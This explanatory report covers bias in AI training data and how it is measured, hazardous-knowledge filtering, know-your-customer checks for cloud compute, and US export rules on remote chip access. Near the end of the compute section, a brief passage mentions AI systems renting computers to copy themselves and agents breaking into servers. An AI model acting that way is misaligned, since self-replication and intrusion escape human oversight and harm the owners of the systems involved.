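Weights also can't bring back what the filter removed. If the ten missing images of women included every competitive swimmer, a weight of 1.25 on the other 40 restores the number of women but not the swimmers. Collecting new pictures would restore both. The developer could also *rebalance* the data by deleting 7.5 images of men. This is free, but it throws away useful material.

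Another remedy is to add *counterexamples*. A developer whose model associates boys with mathematics could add stories in which girls excel at it, or copy existing stories and swap the boys' and girls' names. The added stories have to vary enough that the model learns to associate girls with mathematics generally, not just in one type of story. Swapping produces nonsense in some texts, such as a history of women's suffrage in which men campaign for the vote.

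All these methods get harder to use as the number of characteristics grows. With nine characteristics and only two groups for each, a developer would have to balance 512 combinations, many of them with few examples. Dodge and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to control many biases at once by choosing which websites to include.

The other remedies depend on documentation, though documentation does not itself change the model. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers record where their text came from, what it contains and what they removed. Researchers could identify the dialects missing from C4 only because they could compare versions with and without the blocklist.

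### What a bias score measures

Developers also need to check whether changing the data has changed the model. One common test is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *BBQ*), which covers stereotypes documented in the United States. It contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions in nine categories, such as age, disability, religion and race, and two more categories that combine characteristics.

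In one example, a girl and a boy stay behind after a math lesson. The questions are who is bad at math and, separately, who is good at it. In the *ambiguous* version, the story doesn't include the answer, so the model should choose "unknown". The *disambiguated* version adds a sentence in which the boy finds the class too easy and the girl is afraid of failing, or the reverse.

For ambiguous questions, the bias score is

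*s* = (1 − accuracy) × (2*b* ÷ *n* − 1)

where *b* is the number of answers that match the stereotype and *n* is the number of answers that name either person. Accuracy is the share of correct "unknown" answers. The score runs from −100%, when every answer contradicts the stereotype, to 100%, when every answer matches it. For disambiguated questions, the formula leaves out the first factor, because a named person is then the correct answer.

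The ambiguous formula simplifies to the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of opposite ones. These invented models each answer 100 ambiguous questions:

| Model | "Unknown" | Matches the stereotype | Contradicts it | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 15 | 5 | 10% |
| B | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| C | 0 | 55 | 45 | 10% |
| D | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Models A and C have the same score, although C makes an unsupported guess about someone every time. Model B gets a perfect score despite 20 such guesses, because they cancel out. Readers therefore need to see the accuracy as well as the bias score.

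The systems that Parrish and colleagues tested for bias in 2021 did badly. When UnifiedQA, the strongest of them, wrongly named someone in an ambiguous story, its answer matched the stereotype about 77% of the time. When asked whose room was sloppy in one story about two students, it named the obese student in 80.1% of cases and never named the other student.

Recent models have bias scores close to zero, but some lost accuracy in getting there. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported near-zero bias, but accuracy on questions with a stated answer had fallen from 88% to 81% to 72% over recent versions. When Opus 4.8 got such a question wrong, it nearly always replied that the answer could not be determined. That reply would be useless to someone who had just told the model which student was struggling. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) uses the term "vacuous neutrality" in its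 study of small models, and the term also fits this problem.

Parrish and colleagues warned that a score near zero doesn't prove that a model is unbiased, because most categories use only 25 story templates. The stories are also short, in English and about American stereotypes. *BharatBBQ* (2025) adapts the test to India and adds a score that separates stereotyping from a general preference for one group's name. Neither test measures bias in how a model ranks job applicants.

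### Bias in current models can run either way

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested how 14 models screen job applications, using a method from field experiments on human employers. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, selected White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants. OpenAI's 2024 model favored Black applicants by 0.61 points, and its 2026 model showed no racial gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men by 1.92 points, while the later models either favored women or showed no gap.

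*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) also found evidence of the reversal, on a larger scale. The 29 models it examined generally favored women and Black applicants but penalized disabled applicants, though much less than human employers did in experiments. The study links these effects to alignment, the part of post-training meant to make a model follow its developer's values.

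Correcting a model's bias after pretraining can go too far for one group and not far enough for another. One plausible reason is that examples about avoiding racism and sexism train a model to take race and sex into account, when a fair screener should ignore them. Those examples may have covered disabled applicants less. Outsiders can't test this explanation on commercial models without knowing what the examples were.

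Post-training still has practical advantages. A developer can repeat it whenever a test finds a problem, whereas changing the pretraining data may require retraining the whole model. Post-training can also teach a rule that no collection of web pages states clearly, such as judging an application only on qualifications. Neither hiring study provides evidence that changing the pretraining data alone would have worked better, because neither could compare commercial models that differed only in their training data.

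### Why filtering works better against dangerous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full data and others on data without documents on biology that could help with weapons.

The filter started with a list of terms, much like C4's blocklist, but flagged a document only if it contained at least two of them. In the main phase of training, the researchers discarded every flagged document, or 8.42% of the total. In a later phase, they tried running flagged documents through a classifier based on meaning. Many harmless texts were kept as a result, and the share removed fell from 9.36% to 4.96%. The classifier used less than 1% of the compute required to train the model.

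The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did as well as the unfiltered one on standard tests of other subjects. Further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed did not restore that knowledge. But the models could use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and no defense in the study withstood further training combined with such prompts.

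A laboratory technique is a much narrower target than bias because it appears in a small number of documents, which a filter can find. A stereotype can come from millions of ordinary, harmless sentences. For example, a filter has no reason to remove an accurate news report about a male chief executive, but thousands of such reports can teach a model that chief executives are men.

O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish between knowledge, which filtering seems to suppress, and *propensities*, or behavioral tendencies, which it may not. They discuss two other 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behavior than models trained with it. A model may need examples of abuse in its training data to recognize and reject it. If bias works like a propensity, deleting every racist text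 would be a poor remedy, and it would also remove much of the history of racism from the training data.

Adding text to the training data can fail too. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model rewrite biology documents to include false information, then mixed the results into the training data. This did little to suppress the dangerous knowledge, and further training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores. True stories about female engineers might work better than false biology, but a developer should compare a model trained on them with one trained without them before claiming that they reduce bias.

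The same experiments suggest a weakness in post-training. One post-training method, *circuit breaking*, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. It quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models still lacked the harmful knowledge. The study didn't test fairness, but if corrections for bias are equally fragile, a company that trains a downloaded model on its own documents could undo them by accident.

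On this evidence, a developer would do best to address bias in both pretraining and post-training. It can add documents covering missing dialects and countries before pretraining, since post-training can hardly replace millions of them, and then use post-training to correct how the model treats people.

### Which result counts as unbiased?

Reweighting requires a target, which the data can't supply. In a hypothetical case, 20 of 100 pictures of chief executives show women, while women hold 30% of such jobs.

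| Target | Weight for women's pictures | Weight for men's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| The collected data, 20% women | 1 | 1 |
| The profession, 30% women | 1.5 | 0.875 |
| Equal numbers | 2.5 | 0.625 |

Each target is defensible. Matching the collected data may be the least arbitrary choice, matching the profession's figures is the most accurate, and using equal numbers avoids giving girls the impression that the job isn't for them. But no set of weights can meet all three, so a company's promise to reduce bias means little unless the company says which target it will use.

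The case for equal treatment is stronger for decisions about individuals. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* treats a preference for either race as unfair. Parrish and colleagues apply a related principle to facts about groups. Older people are more likely to have trouble hearing, but that doesn't justify assuming that a particular older person in a story is the one who can't hear. Someone who supports preferences that offset past discrimination could reject the hiring study's standard, but an employer would presumably want to decide whether to use such preferences rather than find them hidden in a model.

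The dispute entered US government policy in July 2025, when President Trump signed an order on "woke AI". According to Fortune (2025), it barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" and named diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI. The order covers only federal purchases, so it doesn't restrict which models developers sell to other customers.

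It is reasonable to demand accuracy, but that doesn't settle which target to choose. An official could object that a model that draws equal numbers of male and female executives misrepresents the profession. An uncorrected model that draws almost no female executives would also be inaccurate, because some women do hold the job. And in many political disputes, people disagree about values, which can't be judged by accuracy.

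Two developers published tests of political bias later that year. One of them, Anthropic, wants Claude to give balanced, factually accurate information without volunteering political opinions. Its test compares a model's responses to requests from opposing political sides, and AI models grade whether the responses are equally helpful.

eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* reports that on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Two competitors' models scored higher than Anthropic's, which makes the test harder to dismiss as advertising. But Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 28% of cases, so a model can evidently treat both sides alike by writing an equally one-sided essay for each.

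The grader also affects the result. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts, it disagreed with Claude most about how to grade Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes judged a pair of answers even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. As with Opus 4.8's "cannot be determined", the test's designers have to decide whether an unhelpful answer counts as fair.

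OpenAI tested its models for political bias with 500 prompts based on its Model Spec, the rulebook for how ChatGPT should behave. Fox News reported that the company found significantly less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models, and Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* put the reduction at 30%. OpenAI also called political bias an open research problem. OpenAI wrote the rules, built the test and ran it, so the improvement shows progress toward its own idea of objectivity, which its critics may not share.

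### Can outsiders check the promise?

Outsiders with access to a model can check its behavior fairly well by submitting paired job applications or asking the BBQ questions, as the 2026 studies of hiring did. But they usually can't check whether the developer reduced bias in the training data, or whether a change in the data explains an improvement.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 gives a typical level of detail about training data. It lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data as sources, and mentions "deduplication and classification" among the cleaning methods. Its training-data section doesn't give each source's share or describe what the classifiers removed. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none explained precisely what they filtered, how much, or how they judged the result.

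The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on what they disclose, has repeatedly found that training data is one of the areas they disclose least about. The index scores disclosure rather than fairness, so a developer could earn points by describing a badly skewed dataset. That would still help, because others could see the skew.

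Two laws now require developers to disclose some information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary calls for the names of large public datasets and the web domains from which developers took the most text. A reader could use this list to spot a heavy reliance on American sites. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including whether and why they cleaned or modified the data.

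Neither law requires a developer to report how much of each dialect its filters removed, or how the balance between groups changed. A company could therefore comply with both and still use a filter as skewed as C4's. Developers have some good reasons for secrecy, since a full list of sources would help competitors and a detailed account of a biology filter might help people find the dangerous documents.

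Those reasons don't apply to simple counts. A developer could publish how often a few dozen words for groups of people appear before and after filtering, and what share of the text in each dialect the filtering removed, without revealing any documents. In 2022, OpenAI needed only a few minutes to count such words in hundreds of millions of captions.

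## How would know-your-customer checks on cloud computing work?

Under the main proposals, compute providers would identify any customer renting enough chips to train a frontier model, find out who owns it and roughly how much compute it uses, and report suspicious cases to the government. These checks would work best on an unfamiliar company that rents from one large provider. They would be much less effective against a developer with its own data centers or a criminal who runs a model someone else trained.

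### What banks do

The idea comes from the rules against money laundering. When a company opens a bank account in the US, the bank has to identify it, verify the details and find its *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control it. A US Treasury rule from 2022 counted anyone who held at least 25% of a company or had substantial control over it as a beneficial owner. The bank also judges how risky its customers are, checks the riskier ones more closely, monitors accounts and reports suspicious activity to the Treasury.

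According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few institutions complied. Reports rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985 for ignoring the requirements, but customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people broke large sums into smaller ones. Congress later made this practice, called *structuring*, a crime.

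The system is also expensive. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim expect checks on compute to be a much lighter burden because very few customers rent enough to train a frontier model.

### The same steps for compute

| Step | At a bank | At a compute provider |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Name, address and legal form | The same, plus directors, board members and the purpose of the compute |
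| Verify the identity | Check documents and registries | The same, including foreign registries |
| Find the real owners | People who own or control the company | The same, and anyone to whom the customer sublets the compute |
| Monitor activity | Payments in and out | Chip-hours, and whether the pattern of use fits the stated purpose |
| Report suspicion | Suspicious activity, to the Treasury | Customers that fit a high-risk profile, to the government |

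In May 2023, Microsoft called for a know-your-customer program to increase accountability in AI development. Later that year, Egan and Heim proposed a scheme for customers whose compute use exceeds a threshold. They suggested starting at the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had then reached. The government would review the threshold regularly with industry. It might lower the threshold if training became more efficient, or raise it if society became better at managing the risks. Providers would keep a record whenever they granted or refused compute above the threshold.

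A new unit in the Department of Commerce would run the scheme and could order a provider to stop serving a customer. Egan and Heim had the banks' early record in mind when they called for meaningful fines and suggested rewards for employees who report violations. They also wanted the US to seek similar rules abroad, eventually through a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which promotes international standards against money laundering and lists countries with weak safeguards.

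In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed a larger role for cloud providers. Besides keeping records, providers would protect models against theft, verify what customers report about their work, and limit or end access for those who break the rules. For example, a developer might have to prove that it had notified the government of a large training run before it could use the chips. Heim and his coauthors offered this as a concept for debate rather than a finished policy.

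### From a bill to FLOP

To convert the chip-hours on a customer's bill into training compute, a provider can use a method that Heim and colleagues describe:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

*Utilization* is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has a peak speed of just under 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At 40% utilization, one chip performs

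0.4 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the level at which a 2023 executive order required reports, therefore takes

10^26 ÷ (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

A customer that rents 20,000 H100s adds 480,000 chip-hours to its account every day. Egan and Heim propose warnings as a customer approaches the threshold, for instance at 50% and 80% of it.

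| Share of 10^26 FLOP | Chip-hours | Day reached |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, first warning | 35 million | 73 |
| 80%, second warning | 56 million | 117 |
| 100%, access ends unless the checks are complete | 70 million | 146 |

In practice, the provider would usually know much earlier. An order of this size costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so the customer normally has to negotiate it with a sales team.

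The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. At 100% utilization, the same customer would reach the threshold on day 59. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilization, or 130 million chip-hours. The formula above gives only 83 million at that utilization. A law would have to specify the assumptions along with the threshold, or two providers could reach different conclusions about the same customer.

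Billing records also overstate the compute used to train any single model. Egan and Heim note that a developer may use two to four times as much compute as the training requires, because it refines the model repeatedly. A customer whose rentals add up to 10^26 FLOP might have trained a model with only a quarter to half of that.

### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers to find out what a provider can learn without reading a customer's code or data.

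| Information | Do providers collect it? | What it helps establish | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Yes, much of it |
| Number of chips and hours | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer can have used | Hardly, if at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the customer is training a model or running one | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
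| How busy each chip is | Some do | The same, more precisely | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Code and training data | No | What the model is learning | Providers normally can't inspect it |

A frontier training run looks unusual from outside. As of 2024, Heim and colleagues expected such a run to use tens of thousands of chips steadily, with heavy data traffic among them and little to or from the internet. Researchers have trained classifiers on signals like these to recognize AI workloads, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests.

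That accuracy would still produce many false alarms, as it does with misuse detectors, because few workloads are frontier training runs. If a provider had 1,000 large workloads and 10 were frontier training runs, a classifier that was wrong 5% of the time would find nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 50 others. The researchers also ran most of the test workloads themselves, in more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data center. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who deliberately disguise their work.

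Even a perfect classifier would show only that a customer was training a large model. A drug company and a weapons program could rent the same chips and use them in the same pattern. The provider can't tell which data the model learns from, whether the customer has run any dangerous-capability evaluations, or what the results were.

*Confidential computing* might eventually narrow this gap. Many recent chips have a closed-off area that keeps code and data hidden from the provider. With further development, customers could use this area to prove one fact, such as that they had run a particular evaluation, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use.

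The case for customer checks depends on four assumptions, each partly true: that frontier developers rent their compute, that providers notice large-scale use, that a customer's identity helps predict the risk, and that a provider can stop the harm by cutting off access.

### Developers with their own data centers

Several leading developers don't rent computing power from an independent company. Google builds data centers for its own products, and Meta uses its computing power mainly in-house. OpenAI had close financial ties to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon, when Heim and colleagues wrote. Heim and colleagues warned that a provider and a developer who both profit from rapid progress have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports.

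One proposal is to apply the rules to a company's internal use of computing too, so that it can't escape them by claiming to have no customer. Regulators could inspect in-house data centers directly, protect whistleblowers and require some independence between a provider and the developers it is tied to. This is sensible, but it is no longer really a know-your-customer check, since a company like Google doesn't need to verify its own identity. The company would instead have to measure its own compute and let an auditor verify the figure.

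*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that rules tied to compute would place little burden on industry, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. But a government already knows who most of those companies are, so it would learn more from identity checks on customers it didn't expect, such as a new company with unexplained money or a front for a foreign military.

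### Divided work and cheaper training

A customer could avoid a threshold by splitting its work among several providers, just as people split deposits among banks. Ansari thinks identity checks are straightforward at a single provider and that coordination between providers is the hard part.

Heim and colleagues reply that large training runs are difficult to divide. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, say at 10^26 FLOP, a developer planning a run of 10^27 would have to split it among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. Few companies have that much capacity, and training works best on chips with fast connections to each other. But the argument is much weaker for smaller increases, because a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would need only three providers.

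Providers could catch more of this by comparing customer lists, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. Egan and Heim point out that US authorities have accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. This method would find a customer that rents from both providers under its own name, but it would not match two apparently unrelated companies with the same secret owner unless each provider had already identified that owner.

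More efficient training is probably a bigger long-term problem than divided work. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call for a worldwide system for halting dangerous training runs. They warn that better methods would soon make any fixed threshold outdated, and propose an expert panel to adjust it when a model matches earlier performance with less compute.

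A lower threshold would bring in many more customers. If training became twice as efficient every year (a hypothetical rate), then after three years a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model with an eighth of the compute, or about 4,000 H100s for 90 days. Many more companies could afford that, and most of them would have harmless plans. The government would then have to either check a much larger group or let some capable models go unnoticed.

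### What identity can predict

Knowing a customer's identity is most useful when the government already has a reason to refuse that customer. Egan and Heim propose that providers check customers and their owners against US sanctions lists and the Entity List, which names organizations subject to special export restrictions. Other possible warning signs they identify include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than current frontier models need.

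Some of these signs are crude. A director's affiliation with a foreign university is weak evidence of what a company will build, and a provider that treated it as a serious warning could turn away many legitimate researchers. Unexplained funding is a better reason to ask questions, because the customer can answer them. A request for record amounts of compute could come from a dangerous newcomer or from a leading developer carrying out its announced plans.

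A well-known company with honest owners and transparent funding can also train a dangerous model, and GPT-6 Astra came from a developer that would pass any identity check. Checking such customers doesn't predict the risk, but it establishes who is responsible if something goes wrong. It could also give the government a chance to ask for test results before a training run continues.

Determined buyers will try to hide who they are, and may use shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, or forged documents, which AI has made easier to produce. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment that accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the allegations, they showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers with false serial-number stickers, and one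 of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A check of a customer's documents would be easier to fool than a physical inspection.

Because few customers rent at this scale, providers could investigate each one thoroughly. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on high-risk customers and their owners, and Heim and colleagues think similar measures may be necessary for compute. Avellar and Grunewald rate stronger customer checks by chip exporters as "medium" in effectiveness, because they consider the checks good for screening buyers before a sale but no substitute for monitoring afterwards.

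Egan and Heim also mention AI systems that try to rent computers to make copies of themselves. Requiring a real legal entity behind every large account would make this harder. It wouldn't stop agents that break into servers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, because they never open an account.

### Cutting off access

A provider can easily close an account, but it can't block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. If a regulator banned a model, the provider would have to shut down all of the customer's work or trust the customer to remove the model.

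The provider also has to cut off the customer before training ends. After that, the customer can copy the weights elsewhere and run them on far fewer chips. A check that finishes on day 146 of the example above might identify the developer after the model exists, so the provider should complete it when the customer places the order. Providers may hesitate to cut off a customer who is paying them many millions of dollars, especially on uncertain evidence.

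Customers who lose access, or expect to, can go abroad. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers for this reason. Those customers might turn to other providers or to Chinese hardware, and the US would then know less about their work. Egan and Heim preferred to let most customers stay and restrict only the largest or most worrying uses.

American rules would still apply widely, because US companies owned most of the world's large data centers in 2023. To bring in other countries, Heim and colleagues discuss selling advanced chips only to those that adopt similar checks. This could work while the US and its partners control the production of such chips, but it would give other countries a strong reason to make their own. The researchers acknowledge that this could damage the American chip industry and weaken US leadership in technology.

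### When somebody else trained the model

The scheme by Egan and Heim mainly concerns training, but people can also do great harm with a finished model. An attacker who downloads one needs only enough compute to run it, which may be far below any training threshold. Running many copies for a long time can also make a model more effective, as AISI found when it gave models more tokens in simulated attacks.

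Checks are harder once a model is trained and in use. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a training customer is usually large, easy to identify and committed to a long job, while finished models receive a huge number of small, often automated requests. The paper also cites an argument that very capable downloadable models make control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete, because people can run these models in many places.

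A provider could instead look for unusual amounts of computing. Somebody who uses AI to search millions of lines of code for security flaws might consume far more than an ordinary customer. But *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that such use would stand out reliably, since legitimate customers also run models at large scale. It also suggests automatically scanning what selected customers do, which might detect misuse more directly, but questions whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

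Privacy is a stronger objection here than to checks on training. Reading requests to a model can reveal somebody's illness or legal troubles, while counting a company's chip-hours reveals little about any person. Heim and colleagues would therefore limit their scheme to large-scale work by a small number of companies. They also note that European data-protection law is much stricter about personal data than company data.

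That doesn't remove the problem entirely. The information Egan and Heim might require about owners and key staff includes dates of birth and home addresses, which are personal data even when a company supplies them. Foreign customers may also worry about where the records go. European judges have struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the US because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, that a provider report a customer to the government of the allied country where the customer is based. That government could then share some information with the US.

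### What providers already do

By early 2024, cloud providers already had most of the information needed for a basic check. Heim and colleagues examined the policies of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and three smaller companies, CoreWeave, FluidStack and Lambda Labs. Providers typically collected customers' names, contact details, identity documents, bank or card details, login locations, and information about their organizations. They used these records for billing, marketing, maintenance and fraud detection, and shared some with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk.

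Some providers also used technical data to understand customers' workloads, mainly to make their services run better. They could have used the same data to recognize a large training run. To implement the scheme that Egan and Heim propose, providers would still have to trace beneficial owners, monitor compute use against the government's threshold, share information with competitors and report high-risk cases to the government.

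The difference in purpose affects how closely a provider checks its customers. A fraud check succeeds if the customer pays and doesn't abuse the service, and a well-funded front company can meet both conditions. Egan and Heim suggest that sales teams may already do something like a know-your-customer check on very large orders to make sure the customer can pay.

These are business practices rather than public commitments, so a provider that loses customers to a less careful competitor can relax them without breaking a promise.

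## What must cloud and data-center operators check today?

Since November 19, 2026, a US export rule has in effect required many data centers outside the United States to find out whether their customers are owned by companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Operators that can't or won't provide this information may be unable to buy American AI chips. Cloud providers have no such duty for computers inside the US. In January 2024, the government proposed requiring them to check customers' identities and report large training runs, but there is no sign that it finished the rule.

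### The checks proposed in 2024

The first federal plan for customer checks targeted hackers, who can rent American servers under false names and disappear before investigators trace an attack. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Department of Commerce to propose rules requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them.

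In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to propose that cloud providers report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Until the department defined such models technically, the order used 10^26 operations as the main criterion. A separate provision required companies to report any computing cluster they owned that could perform 10^20 operations a second, roughly the peak 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s.

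The department published one proposal for both orders on January 29, 2024. US providers would have had to:

- find out whether each customer, or anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it, was foreign
- collect and verify foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and other contact information
- make sure that foreign resellers of their services ran the same checks
- certify their procedures to the department every year
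- report a foreign customer's training run within 15 days if the model met the department's definition

A report on a training run would have covered the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected dates and the security of the model's weights. The department could also have ordered providers to restrict or cut off foreign customers it linked to malicious cyber activity. Providers with a good enough program against abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

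This was close to the scheme that Egan and Heim had proposed a few months earlier, but it left out American customers. Providers would still have had to ask every customer where they came from, so they would have borne part of the cost of universal checks without producing a complete record of who was training large models.

The comment period ended on April 29, 2024. The department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the reports on training runs, on January 20, 2025, and there is no sign that it has issued one since. The 2021 order remained in force, so the department could still finalize the identity-check requirements.

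### How renting stayed legal

Export controls developed separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs them, has required licenses to sell advanced chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the requirement to cover sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery.

BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia. Southeast Asian countries soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026)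 cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licenses to export chips to any country, on terms that varied by country group, and it also controlled the weights of some advanced models. Industry and US allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

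Customer checks remained in narrower forms. In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to a data center that trains models for Chinese companies was a *red flag* for possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The administration also wrote know-your-customer (KYC) terms into individual deals, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allowed some chip sales to China if, among other conditions, the buyer ran "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

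The wider rule was announced during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China and opened a criminal investigation in 2025. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned about a week before the announcement, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

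BIS (2026) described the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual way for an agency to describe its own regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the phrase as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. The rule also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

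### What a supplier has to find out

A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million *aggregate TPP*. US export rules measure chip performance as total processing performance (TPP), and aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The requirement also covers servers that contain the chips, and related software and technology. BIS decides on applications case by case.

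"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. To show it lacks such knowledge, a supplier has to obtain information about the data center's checks on its customers and be able to give it to BIS. The checks should reveal whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

This question is broader than the license requirement. Suppose a Chinese investor owns 10% of a Singapore company. The checks may reveal the investor, but the company's use wouldn't count toward the 12 million because its headquarters and ultimate parent are outside China. BIS wants the wider information because a Chinese company could restructure or spin off a subsidiary to get around the rule.

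If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a red flag. Unless the supplier resolves it before the sale, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the prohibited use. When checks are voluntary, a provider that asks its customers few questions can win business from a stricter one. The export rule removes this incentive, because a data center that does so may not get its next shipment of chips.

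A company with a hidden Chinese owner could still pass the check. BIS could punish a supplier that ignored obvious signs, but the presumption doesn't help when the paperwork is complete but false.

### Intermediaries and later changes of use

A Chinese company could also use chips through another firm. According to the rule's preamble, the restriction covers a data center whose customer is from an unlisted country but trains models for a company from a listed one, takes part in the training, or provides it with models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that data centers may need to rewrite their contracts to learn about their customers' customers. If a Tokyo startup rents 1,000 H100s and supplies a model to a Shanghai bank, the rule could cover the startup's data center even if the bank doesn't know about it.

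The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data center buys chips for Japanese customers and later gives Chinese companies access above the threshold, BIS treats this as a transfer within the country, which requires a license even if the chips never move. Whoever has the chips must apply, even if it had no part in importing them. Suppliers that sell without a license must warn recipients about this requirement, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

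An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among connected sites, because the rule adds up access across *linked data centers*, which share resources and workloads as a single system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to restricted customers from the rest. A customer might still rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated companies without any of those companies crossing the threshold. It is unclear whether three Chinese customers with 300 H100s each at a single data center count separately, at 4.7 million TPP apiece, or together, at 14.2 million.

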